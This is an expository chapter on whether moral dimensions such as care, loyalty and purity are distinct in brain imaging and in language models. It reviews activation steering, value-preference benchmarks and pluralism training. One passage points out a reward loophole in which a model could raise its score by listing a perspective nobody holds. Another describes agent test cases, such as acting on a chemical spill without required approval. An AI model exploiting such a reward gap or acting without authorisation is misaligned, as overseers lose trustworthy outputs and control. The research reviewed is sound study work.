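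If approval of loyalty and deference is widespread, the hospital's system can reasonably ask nurses from any country whether either matters to their view of the mandate. The hospital would need more evidence to score each nurse separately on loyalty and deference and then compare nurses who grew up in different countries. It would need to know that loyalty and deference are distinct in each group and that the questions work the same way for all of them.

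## Whether the brain treats the moral dimensions separately

Questionnaires show only how people differ from one another. Brain imaging lets researchers compare one person's responses to different kinds of wrongdoing, so it might also show whether that person uses different mental processes for each. If the brain treats care, loyalty and purity separately, a designer would have a reason to list them separately that doesn't depend on the wording of a questionnaire.

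### Comparing averages and decoding patterns

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow a few seconds after nerve cells become more active. The scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 3 millimetres across, each containing a very large number of cells. A single reading means little, so researchers compare conditions, for example by subtracting the activity recorded while people read neutral stories from the activity recorded while they read about a betrayal.

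The traditional method compares a region's average activity in two conditions. Decoding uses the pattern of activity across voxels. Researchers train an algorithm on some of the scans, then test whether it can predict from other scans which kind of story a person was reading.

Suppose a region has two voxels. Stories about cruelty produce activity of 3 in the first voxel and 1 in the second, and stories about disloyalty produce the reverse. The region's average is 2 in both cases, so comparing averages shows no difference, but a decoder can easily tell the two kinds of story apart.

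Researchers compare a decoder's accuracy with chance, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally common categories, chance is 50%, and with seven it is about 14%. Suppose a decoder classifies 70 stories, ten from each of seven categories, and gets 20 right. Guessing would get about 10 right on average, and 20 or more only about 0.15% of the time. The result is strong evidence that the patterns differ, even though the decoder misclassifies 50 of the 70 stories.

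Even an accurate decoder wouldn't show that each category has its own mechanism. A brain region might track only how much harm people perceive, as dyadic morality might lead us to expect. If its activity averaged 6 for cruelty and 4 for disloyalty, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average, a decoder that guessed "cruelty" whenever activity was above 5 would be right 69% of the time. The region would still be doing the same job for both kinds of story. Differences in how vivid or upsetting the stories are could also let a decoder tell the categories apart.

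A stricter test would use stories that people consider equally harmful and upsetting. Researchers could train the decoder to distinguish disloyalty from disobedience in stories about work, then test it on stories about families. If it still succeeded, the details of the stories would be a less likely explanation for the result.

### Six foundations in a shared network

*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) used both methods to test moral foundations theory. In the scanner, 64 people rated short descriptions of behaviour. Some described violations of one of six foundations, the original five plus liberty. Others described behaviour that only broke a social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

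On average, moral violations produced more activity than breaches of convention in several regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) and the temporoparietal junction (above and behind the ear). These regions overlap with the ones people use to work out what others believe and intend, an ability called theory of mind. Participants also took longer to rate moral violations. The researchers suggest that people evaluated these acts more deeply, but the extra time could explain some of the extra activity.

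By contrast, the decoder could predict which foundation or social norm a person was judging, and each foundation had a distinguishable pattern of activity spread across the cortex. UC Santa Barbara's announcement, *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, calls these predictions accurate and reliable but gives no percentage. Liberty was one of the six foundations, so the result applies to it as well as to the established ones.

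The results also fit the distinction between individualising and binding foundations, the broad grouping that surveys support best. Violations of the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) produced more activity in regions associated with processing other people's actions than in those associated with oneself. René Weber, who led the team, said he was surprised by how well the brain data matched the distinction. But a story about betraying a team may draw more attention to other people, whatever kind of moral concern it raises.

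Participants' political orientation also affected their brain responses to the foundations. UC Santa Barbara infers that people with different politics probably emphasise "completely different values". The scans can't establish this, since two people's responses might differ because one of them finds a story more familiar or more upsetting. When YouGov respondents compared everyday violations, people on the left and right largely agreed about which were worse.

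The participants were mostly young adults connected to a university (PsyPost, *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition*, 2023). So even if the six patterns are distinct in these people, the study can't show that they are universal.

Frederic Hopp, the first author, concludes that "monism and pluralism are not necessarily mutually exclusive". Monists such as Gray think all moral judgment has a common basis, and pluralists such as Haidt think it has several. Hopp compares moral judgment to vision. One brain region responds to pictures of both faces and houses, but its pattern of activity reveals which a person is looking at. Similarly, people could use one network to judge every kind of wrong and still represent each kind with a different pattern of activity.

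He is right that the two views are compatible in this sense. But a decoder might also distinguish houses from churches, and that wouldn't show that people have a separate mechanism for seeing churches. Researchers choose the categories a decoder has to distinguish, so they can't use its success to decide when to stop dividing those categories further.

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) looked for brain regions where violations of the same kind produce similar patterns of activity. Physical and psychological harms both did so in the precuneus, but purity violations involving disease and those involving sex did so in different sets of regions. If we defined moral dimensions by these patterns, harm would count as one dimension and purity as two.

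### What the stories are about

A decoder trained on moral stories may detect their subject matter instead of any moral judgment. Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues found signs of this in *Is Morality Unified?* (2011). They gave 38 people in a scanner stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, along with neutral ones, and asked them to decide whether each act was wrong. They used a moral story only if, in an earlier test, at least 80% of other readers had put it in its intended category and no more than 20% had put it in either of the other two.

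The researchers compared stories about acts each participant condemned with neutral stories. Stories about harmful acts activated regions associated with understanding physical actions, those about dishonest acts activated regions associated with inferring what others think, and those about disgusting acts activated regions associated with emotion. Only a small part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more active for all three. Stories about harmful and dishonest acts activated it even when participants thought the act wasn't wrong.

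These differences may not be evidence for three separate moral systems, because people who read about a punch may imagine the movement whether or not they condemn it. The disgust stories also contained more emotional words. Parkinson and colleagues think the differences came mainly from the content of the stories and the general mental processes that this content engages. If each kind of wrong had its own moral mechanism, we might expect brain activity to differ, for example, between harmful acts that people condemned and those they accepted. The researchers found no such difference within any category, although they didn't have enough data to detect a subtle one.

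The experiment may also understate what moral judgments have in common. Participants had to decide whether the act was wrong in the neutral stories too, so subtracting one condition from the other would remove any brain activity that comes from making that decision.

Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, controlled for content more directly when they tested whether people react to immoral acts with the same disgust they feel towards rotten food. Earlier researchers had found that the two activate overlapping brain regions, but their moral examples also mentioned disgusting things. Oaten and colleagues paired each moral story with a similar one in which nobody did anything wrong. In one moral story, someone deliberately drops a cockroach on a person's food, whereas in the matching story a cockroach runs across the plate by itself.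 A separate group of readers rated the moral stories as more disgusting, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.1.

When 22 people read the stories in a scanner, the immoral and innocent versions activated similar brain regions. After the researchers subtracted the response to the innocent versions, little activity remained, and what was left looked more like the response to stories that made people angry, such as one about stealing from a church collection box. The researchers concluded that the overlap came from the cockroaches and other disgusting content, not from the immorality.

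This is some evidence against the idea that purity judgments rely on a mechanism for physical disgust. But with only 22 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect, and their statistical threshold was lenient enough that some of the remaining activity could be due to chance. Readers also rated the disgusting moral stories 5.0 out of 7 for harm, close to the 5.2 they gave the anger stories. A person who finds a cockroach dropped on their food is an obvious victim, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an impure act that seems to hurt nobody.

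The brain could also use the same regions for two kinds of moral concern but connect them differently for each. Cáceda, James and colleagues (2011), in *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, tested this for care and justice, the concerns Gilligan and Kohlberg disagreed about. Both activated several of the same regions, but the model that best described how those regions influenced each other during care issues didn't work for justice issues, and vice versa.

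The researchers take this as support for two forms of moral thinking. The evidence is weak, because both models had an RMSEA of about 0.58, far above the usual limit of 0.06, although other measures of fit looked better. The researchers also needed a separate model for neutral issues, so a distinctive pattern of connections doesn't necessarily indicate a distinct moral mechanism.

### Four dimensions from a war film

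In everyday life, people rarely encounter wrongs as single-sentence descriptions. For *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to everyday life by scanning 96 people in Turku, Finland, while they watched a 70-minute film set during the Finnish Civil War, without having to judge anything. Another 43 people watched the film in eight-second clips and rated how strongly 20 features were present. Twelve of these features were the good and bad sides of the six foundations, such as care and harm, each rated separately.

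The researchers grouped the features whose ratings rose and fell together:

| Dimension | Features from moral foundations theory | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Care, fairness, loyalty, liberty, sanctity | Moral righteousness, pleasure, calmness |
| Vice | Harm, cheating, betrayal, oppression, degradation | Moral injustice, displeasure, arousal |
| Hierarchy | Authority | Actions that affect a group |
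| Rebellion | Subversion | Actions that affect an individual |

These four dimensions match none of the standard lists. They separate authority from loyalty, which were barely distinguishable in surveys, and combine care with sanctity, which moral foundations theory puts in different groups.

However, the dimensions came from the ratings, not from the brain scans. If the characters who betray people in this film usually hurt them too, betrayal and harm will be grouped together, even if every viewer can tell them apart. A courtroom drama might produce different groups. Including pleasure and displeasure among the features may also have encouraged a division into good and bad.

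After choosing the four dimensions, the researchers found that each was associated with a different pattern of brain activity. Vice activated the widest range of regions, while hierarchy was mostly associated with reduced activity. But they didn't choose the dimensions by testing which list best predicted the scans, so the brain data don't favour four dimensions over six.

The list would also be little help to the hospital manager. The nurses disagree about whether a vaccine mandate is good or bad, and sorting the mandate under virtue or vice would only restate their disagreement.

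The film results do add to the evidence for a shared network. The temporoparietal junction was active for all four dimensions. Chen and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier analysis of 44 social features of the same film, and found that regions that responded to more of the social features tended to respond to more of the moral dimensions. This suggests that people follow the moral side of a story largely with the regions they use to understand other people.

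### What holds up across studies

Imaging studies are often small, so it helps to know which results recur. In one common kind of meta-analysis, researchers collect the locations of peak activity that each study reported and treat each as a blurred sphere, because the exact position is uncertain. They then test whether the spheres from different studies overlap more than randomly scattered ones would.

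*Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition* (Sevinc and Spreng, 2014) combined 40 studies with 772 participants. In 22 studies, people made explicit moral judgments, and in the other 18 they saw or read morally significant material without having to judge it. Both kinds of task activated parts of the default mode network, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. People use this network when they remember events, imagine new ones, or think about themselves and others. Explicit judgments activated the temporoparietal junction more, while the passive tasks activated the left amygdala and a visual region more.

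Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) combined 50 articles in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* and compared dilemmas, where moral principles conflict, with simpler cases, such as judging someone who kills for money. Both activated a similar core network. The two meta-analyses share many studies, including the one by Parkinson and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate studies.

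Fu and colleagues also report differences between the two kinds of task, such as more activity in the temporoparietal junction for dilemmas. For these comparisons they used a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of voxels they tested. If 10,000 voxels had no real difference, about 500 would still pass the threshold by chance. The researchers excluded very small clusters, which removes some of these false positives, but the evidence for these differences is still much weaker than the evidence for the shared network.

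Both meta-analyses show that a shared network appears reliably, but neither sorted studies by moral dimension, so they can't show whether care, loyalty and purity each have their own pattern of brain activity. Another laboratory could test that by running a decoder like Hopp's on new people and new stories.

The best-known research on moral dilemmas, by Joshua Greene's group, is about how people make moral judgments. In the group's 2001 experiment, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, emotionally engaging personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions linked to emotion, and less personal ones produced more in regions linked to working memory. This result is relevant to Greene's dual-process theory, but it provides little evidence about how many kinds of moral concern there are. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) limit their two-system account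 to judgments about physical harm.

### Inferring a mental process from an active region

Many interpretations of these scans infer a mental state from activity in a brain region. For example, a researcher who sees activity in the insula may conclude that the participant felt disgusted, because disgust activates the insula. This reasoning, called reverse inference, is unreliable when many other things also activate the region.

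Suppose 20% of all experiments involve disgust, and the insula is active in 80% of those and in 40% of the rest. Then 16% of all experiments involve disgust and show insula activity (0.2 × 0.8), and another 32% show insula activity without involving disgust (0.8 × 0.4). So when the insula is active, the probability that the experiment involves disgust is only one third (16/48), even though the insula is active in 80% of disgust experiments.

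Insula activity is hard to interpret in the studies above. Cáceda and colleagues found more of it for justice issues than for care issues, and in the Turku film study the insula responded to vice, which covers cheating and betrayal as well as degradation. Activity in the temporoparietal junction is just as hard to interpret. Parkinson and colleagues note that researchers have linked this region to reasoning about beliefs, shifting attention, and distinguishing oneself from others. Participants in the study by Hopp and colleagues may well have been thinking about other people's intentions, but we can't prove that from the location of the activity.

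Decoding is a more careful way to infer what someone is thinking from brain activity, because researchers can measure how often the decoder is wrong. But a decoder can only assign the categories it was trained on, so one trained on the original five foundations couldn't classify a nurse's objection to being forced as a concern about liberty.

### One moral perspective for each brain system

As early as 2006, Blair, Marsh, Finger and colleagues proposed that partly separate brain systems handle different kinds of morality: care, disgust, fairness and social convention. They considered the amygdala and the medial orbitofrontal cortex particularly important for care.

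Later results complicate the link between the amygdala and care. When Parkinson and colleagues compared stories about harm and disgust, the disgust stories produced more activity in the amygdala than the harm stories. In the Turku film study, the amygdala was active for both vice and hierarchy. Blair's group never claimed that the amygdala handles only care, but something close to that would have to be true for a designer to assign care to one brain system.

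Imaging also can't show that a region is necessary for a judgment, because a region may be active without contributing much. Evidence from brain damage would be more convincing. If care and purity had separate mechanisms, damage in one place should leave some patients indifferent to cruelty but still offended by sacrilege, and damage elsewhere should do the reverse. Fu and colleagues describe patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who behave irresponsibly and inappropriately although they still know the moral rules. That is a broad problem with social behaviour and doesn't look like the loss of a single foundation.

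These studies don't support PRISM's link between brain systems and worldviews either. The researchers compared kinds of violation or kinds of task, and none tested whether people override brain systems in a fixed order.

Some researchers doubt that the brain has a system specifically for morality. Young and Dungan (2012) titled their review *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*. *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014) concludes that no brain mechanism, function or type of content both unites moral judgments and sets them apart, and recommends studying carefully defined groups of judgments instead.

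The scans are compatible with both moral foundations theory and dyadic morality. A foundation could be a pattern spread over many general-purpose regions, and people might use those same regions to perceive agents and victims. A designer therefore can't use the scans to choose between the two theories, or between five foundations and six. The scans also don't give her a reason to build a separate component for each item on her list, as the IBM team did with its five moral agents. People seem to tell cruelty from disloyalty while using much the same network for both, and a single model might be able to tell them apart too.

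## Whether language models separate and express the moral dimensions

Researchers can look for moral dimensions more directly in a language model than in a brain, because they can read and change any number inside the model. A designer would like to know whether a model can distinguish loyalty from authority, whether it gives each as much weight as people do, and whether she can get it to express concerns it neglects.

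### A direction for each foundation

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, its internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these activations for each of the original five moral foundations. They tested seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each before and after post-training.

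For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence descriptions of violations, most written by GPT-5-mini in the style of an existing set. To get a direction for the foundation, they averaged the model's activations for these sentences and subtracted the average for sentences about behaviour that only broke a social convention. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for care violations and (1, 1) for unconventional behaviour. The care direction would be (2, 0), which points along the first number. A new text's care score is how far its activation extends in that direction, so a text with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5.

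They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven models, even before post-training, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than comparison posts. So the models had learned these distinctions from predicting text. Post-training strengthened some of them and weakened others.

The separation is modest, though. In a typical model before post-training, a randomly chosen post about authority would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures slightly overstate the separation, because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

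Some pairs of foundations are also further apart than others. In the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. The British voters in Harper and Rhodes' study barely distinguished the two either, but they grouped fairness with care, whereas fairness was closer to authority in 12 of the 14 models.

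### Changing answers by shifting the direction

To test whether the directions influence what a model does, Yu and colleagues used steering, adding a multiple of each direction to the model's activation while it answered the revised moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the score for the matching foundation, subtracting it lowered the score, and the change was roughly proportional to the size of the multiple. At these strengths, scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

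This is good evidence that the directions affect answers rather than just correlate with them. But the researchers tried every layer and kept the one that responded best, so the result of 68 out of 70 shows only that steering worked in at least one layer. They also measured each push's effect only on the matching foundation. Pushing a model towards loyalty may have raised its authority score just as much, which seems likely when the two directions are nearly the same.

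A further test used a direction running from authority to care and a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. A push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The answers moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, but there were fewer than 84 independent tests because some of the scores are averages of others. When the researchers asked the models to place themselves politically, only 4 of 14 moved as predicted.

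### Kinds of moral concern or kinds of topic

Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support theories with several moral dimensions over theories that reduce morality to harm. A simpler explanation is that the directions reflect differences in subject matter. Sentences about disobedience mention fathers, curfews and orders, while sentences about cruelty mention injuries and tears. A model must represent such differences to predict text, whether or not anyone in the text has done wrong.

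The researchers made the sentences similar in length and checked that the moral ones weren't all more negative in tone. These precautions rule out some simple explanations, but not a difference in topic.

Their closer look at the models suggests that topic matters a lot. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction in each layer they examined, and GPT-5.1 described the web pages that activated them most. Psychologists and computer science students then checked the descriptions. Some features assigned to care do respond to descriptions of suffering, but others respond to topics that involve no wrongdoing, such as natural disasters or low-calorie food. Similarly, one authority feature responds to job titles containing "assistant".

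A better test would keep the topic the same and change only whether the act is wrong. If the authority direction responds to wrongdoing, a sentence about a nurse who defies a reasonable instruction should score higher than one about a nurse who follows it. If both score the same, the direction is responding to the topic of hospitals and instructions.

Even success on that test wouldn't settle how human minds work. Gray accepts that loyalty and purity are real values, and people who judged every act by perceived harm could still write about flags and fights in different words. A model trained on their writing would learn separate directions. The near-merger of the loyalty and authority directions also doesn't show that people have a single concern for both. Yu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards compliance, and warn that their results on how the foundations relate aren't a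 direct test of moral foundations theory. They also say it is unclear how the directions would map onto dyadic morality, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to have found evidence against that theory.

These results are useful to a designer even without a theory of the mind. They suggest that one model can hold several kinds of moral content, and that the designer may be able to adjust some kinds without training a separate agent for each.

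### Which foundations models favour

A model could represent loyalty well and still give it little weight. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The models included Claude 3 Opus through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro through 2.5 Pro, and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Grok. He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

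The models broadly agreed with the Americans about which kinds of acts are worse. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty.

To compare whole models, Kirgis plotted each model's ratings as a single point on a two-dimensional map, along with a point for the average person. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the average person, toward less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the average person.

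Kirgis calls the results preliminary because he used few questions and a single human sample. He also can't tell which part of training causes the gap. One possible cause he suggests is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. For example, one description has an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year, which is disloyal, though what he says may well be true.

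The average American's judgments aren't obviously the right target either. Rating disloyalty less severely than most people do is a mistake in a system meant to report their opinions, but it could be defensible in one that gives moral advice. The risk for the hospital manager is that such a model will give too little weight to a nurse whose main objection to a vaccine mandate is that it would get her friends dismissed.

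### Agreement falls where people disagree

Averages also hide disagreement. A model that gives every act the average human rating does not represent people who think the act is fine. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) therefore compared whole distributions of judgments in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 real dilemmas, along with 51,776 verdicts and the reasons for them, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a parent could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't.

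Because the models might have seen the posts in training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each dilemma and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They asked ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. For the best single models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, the share of verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 0.25 on average. Pooling verdicts from different models reduced the difference to 0.22.

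The models did well where people nearly all agreed, but in the most divisive dilemmas the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 0.05 if 95% of people agreed and by 0.5 if they split evenly. A difference of 0.34 on an evenly split dilemma means that the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. The models therefore vary their answers much less than people do, and they are least representative on divisive dilemmas, where someone is most likely to want advice.

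### Sixty values, and how often models use them

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons, using Kaleido, the model from *Value Kaleidoscope*, to extract the values in each explanation. This gave 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to compare, such as the emotional well-being of a particular brother. An algorithm grouped similar expressions into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the clusters, and five people reviewed the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

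People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but models relied on them much more heavily:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| All of the group's own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

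Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values that models neglected most.

The gap looks smaller within a single dilemma. Here the variety of values is measured by normalized entropy, which is 0 when every explanation appeals to the same value and higher when mentions are spread more evenly. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Presumably people bring up different values in different dilemmas, while models return to autonomy and care whatever the subject.

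People who comment on such a forum don't represent the public. Kaleido also learned what counts as a value from GPT-4, so it may recognise values more reliably in a model's polished paragraph than in a blunt comment. But this bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between 81.6% and 35.2%.

The researchers built the list of 60 values from people's reasons instead of a theory. It includes convenience, which none of the psychologists' lists counts as a moral dimension, but which a nurse on night shifts might well mention. The researchers reached 60 by merging thousands of expressions, and another team could have justified stopping at 100 or 40.

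### Getting models to express more

The simplest remedy is to tell a model which values to consider. Russo and colleagues calculated how often people mention each of the 60 values, adjusted these frequencies for the dilemma's topic, and sampled values from them for the model to use in its reasoning. They report that this improved agreement with people by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. If the 13.1% applies to average entropy, entropy would rise from 0.46 to about 0.52, still below people's 0.57. The frequencies came from the forum, so a hospital would need to collect its nurses' reasons to represent them with this method.

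Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead trained models to list several perspectives without being asked. Their algorithm generates a group of responses to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The reward combines coverage, uniqueness and a small bonus for a consistent format. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, where each listed perspective can match only one reference. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed.

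Suppose there are six reference perspectives on the nurses' case and a response lists five perspectives. Three of the five match different references, and two are equivalent to each other. The response's coverage is 3/6, or 0.5, and its uniqueness is 4/5, or 0.8.

The training raised small models' scores considerably. The researchers used a separate language-inference model to score how well responses covered the reference perspectives in 2,000 situations. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 16.6 without special instructions, 27.2 when a prompt asked explicitly for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 19.5, 24.1 and 43.9 under the same three conditions. The researchers also report that the 3-billion-parameter version beat a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model by 37.4% in relative terms, and a system based on *Modular Pluralism*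 by 19.1%.

However, the reference perspectives came from *Value Kaleidoscope*, where GPT-4 wrote them and people only reviewed them. The scores therefore show that a small model can learn to list what GPT-4 would list. The researchers say that the training also carried over to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark. That is better evidence of pluralism because the benchmark uses the views of human participants.

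The reward also has a loophole. If the response about the nurses added a sixth perspective that nobody holds, its coverage would stay at 0.5 and its uniqueness would rise to 5/6. Wu and Bodhwani's validity measure would detect this because it measures the share of listed views that people support, but the reward includes no such check.

### Reasoning under five ethical theories

Listing a perspective is easier than reasoning from it. *MoReBench* (2025) tests reasoning with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. A criterion might be that a response identifies a certain consideration or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, so a response gains points for meeting some and loses points for meeting others. This is a stricter test than PRISM's comparisons with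 GPT-4o because the experts wrote the criteria separately from the answers.

A separate set of 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five ethical theories, tests whether models can reason within a named theory. Four of the theories belong to the usual families: Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, Immanuel Kant's deontology, Aristotle's virtue ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Kant's deontology requires people to act on principles that everyone could follow, and never to treat others merely as means. The fifth is David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

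The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They favoured some moral theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, and the researchers think this may be a side effect of common training methods. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about morality.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. To check that the criteria didn't favour a particular verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not significantly different. Another language model did the grading, and it matched a human expert's grades with 76% accuracy on a standard measure. That is adequate for comparing averages, but too low for trusting the score of a single answer.

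All five theories are Western, and more than half of the experts lived in the United States. The main scores are based on the reasoning that models write before they answer. For models such as GPT-5, outsiders see only a summary of this reasoning, which may omit steps that influenced the answer.

### Whether models are consistent enough to have a perspective

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* questions what all these efforts take for granted. If a model's decision depends on how someone words the case, it makes little sense to say that the model weights loyalty too lightly or reasons as a Kantian. The paper proposes four conditions that a coherent system should meet whatever its values:

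- **Stability**: rewording a case doesn't change the decision.
- **Monotonicity**: as the stakes rise, the decision may change, but it doesn't switch back and forth.
- **Decisiveness**: the system usually makes the same decision when it faces the same case again.
- **Pareto viability**: when everyone involved prefers one option and the relevant authority permits it, the system chooses that option.

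The researchers tested nine models: four from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), four from Chinese companies (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1), and one from a French company (Mistral Large). Each model acted as an agent in three cases. In one, it could stop a chemical spill without the required approval. In another, it could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could explain a company's data policy when it was supposed to send a link. Every case had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times.

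The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four condition scores, so failing any one condition completely gives an overall score of zero. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Upgrade | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
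| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

A 99-point change means the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, although nothing morally relevant had changed. No model met all four conditions in all three cases, and doing well in one case didn't predict doing well in another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* concludes that these agents may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can align.

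That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Three cases are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and the last column reports each model's worst result. Only 5 of 27 monotonicity scores were below 0.9, so the models usually responded sensibly to higher stakes. In a separate test about insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and one of OpenAI's open models refused to break the law at every level of randomness tested. The study also had no human comparison group, so we don't know how much the same rewordings would change people's decisions.

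Decisiveness is also the wrong requirement for pluralistic systems that report what a population thinks, though it makes sense for an agent that has to act. If a model acts with probability *p*, its decisiveness at that level of stakes is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). A system that reproduced a 60–40 split in public opinion would score only 0.04, even though matching that split is the goal of distributional pluralism.

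The results on stability are harder to answer, because even if a system varies its answers to match a population, the proportions shouldn't depend on punctuation. The researchers suggest that a model may have a stable policy that irrelevant wording obscures, in which case better training could reveal it, or that it may have no stable policy. The directions that Yu and colleagues found don't show which explanation is right, because a model can represent loyalty the same way every time and still act on it inconsistently.

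Instability also weakens the earlier findings about preferences, because Kirgis gave each model only one version of each description. Some of the differences he found between models might shrink or reverse with other wordings. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to later models.

The hospital can check its own system without resolving any of this. The manager could ask about the vaccine mandate in five wordings, several times each, and compare the considerations listed. If the objection to employers forcing nurses to get vaccinated appears for only two of the five wordings, she will know that the system can express that view but doesn't do so reliably.

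## What could justify a list of perspectives, and how long it should be

Suppose the hospital's system passes this check and mentions the objection to being forced under all five wordings. Better measurement still can't settle whether the system should count that objection against a mandate. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A designer makes the same unexplained move if she reasons that many nurses feel compulsory injection is wrong, so her system should treat it as at least partly wrong.

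Her argument needs another premise, for example that a system should give weight to any intuition that many people feel strongly. But many white people in the segregated American South felt strongly that hospitals shouldn't treat Black and white patients on the same ward, and few designers would want a system to count that feeling in favour of segregation. She could instead say which intuitions deserve weight, or argue that people have a claim to representation even when their intuitions are wrong.

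### Greene's case against some intuitions

Joshua Greene, who proposed the dual-process theory, thinks psychology can help us decide which intuitions deserve weight. He points out that in the trolley problem, people are much more willing to drop the large man onto the track by pulling a switch that opens a trapdoor than to push him with their hands. Their intuition seems to respond partly to muscular force. If we agree that muscular force makes no moral difference in itself, we have a reason to trust the intuition less.

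Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It combines a fact about why people make a judgment with a claim about which factors matter morally, and only the first comes from psychology. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument rests entirely on the moral claim. He is right that the psychological facts alone don't discredit the intuition, but he goes slightly too far, because without the experiments nobody would have known how much the intuition depends on muscular force.

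Greene's other argument relies less on agreement about what matters. He compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions their makers had in mind. Intuitions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, he argues, so we should expect them to work well only on problems like the ones that shaped them. On unfamiliar problems, people should switch to manual mode and reason.

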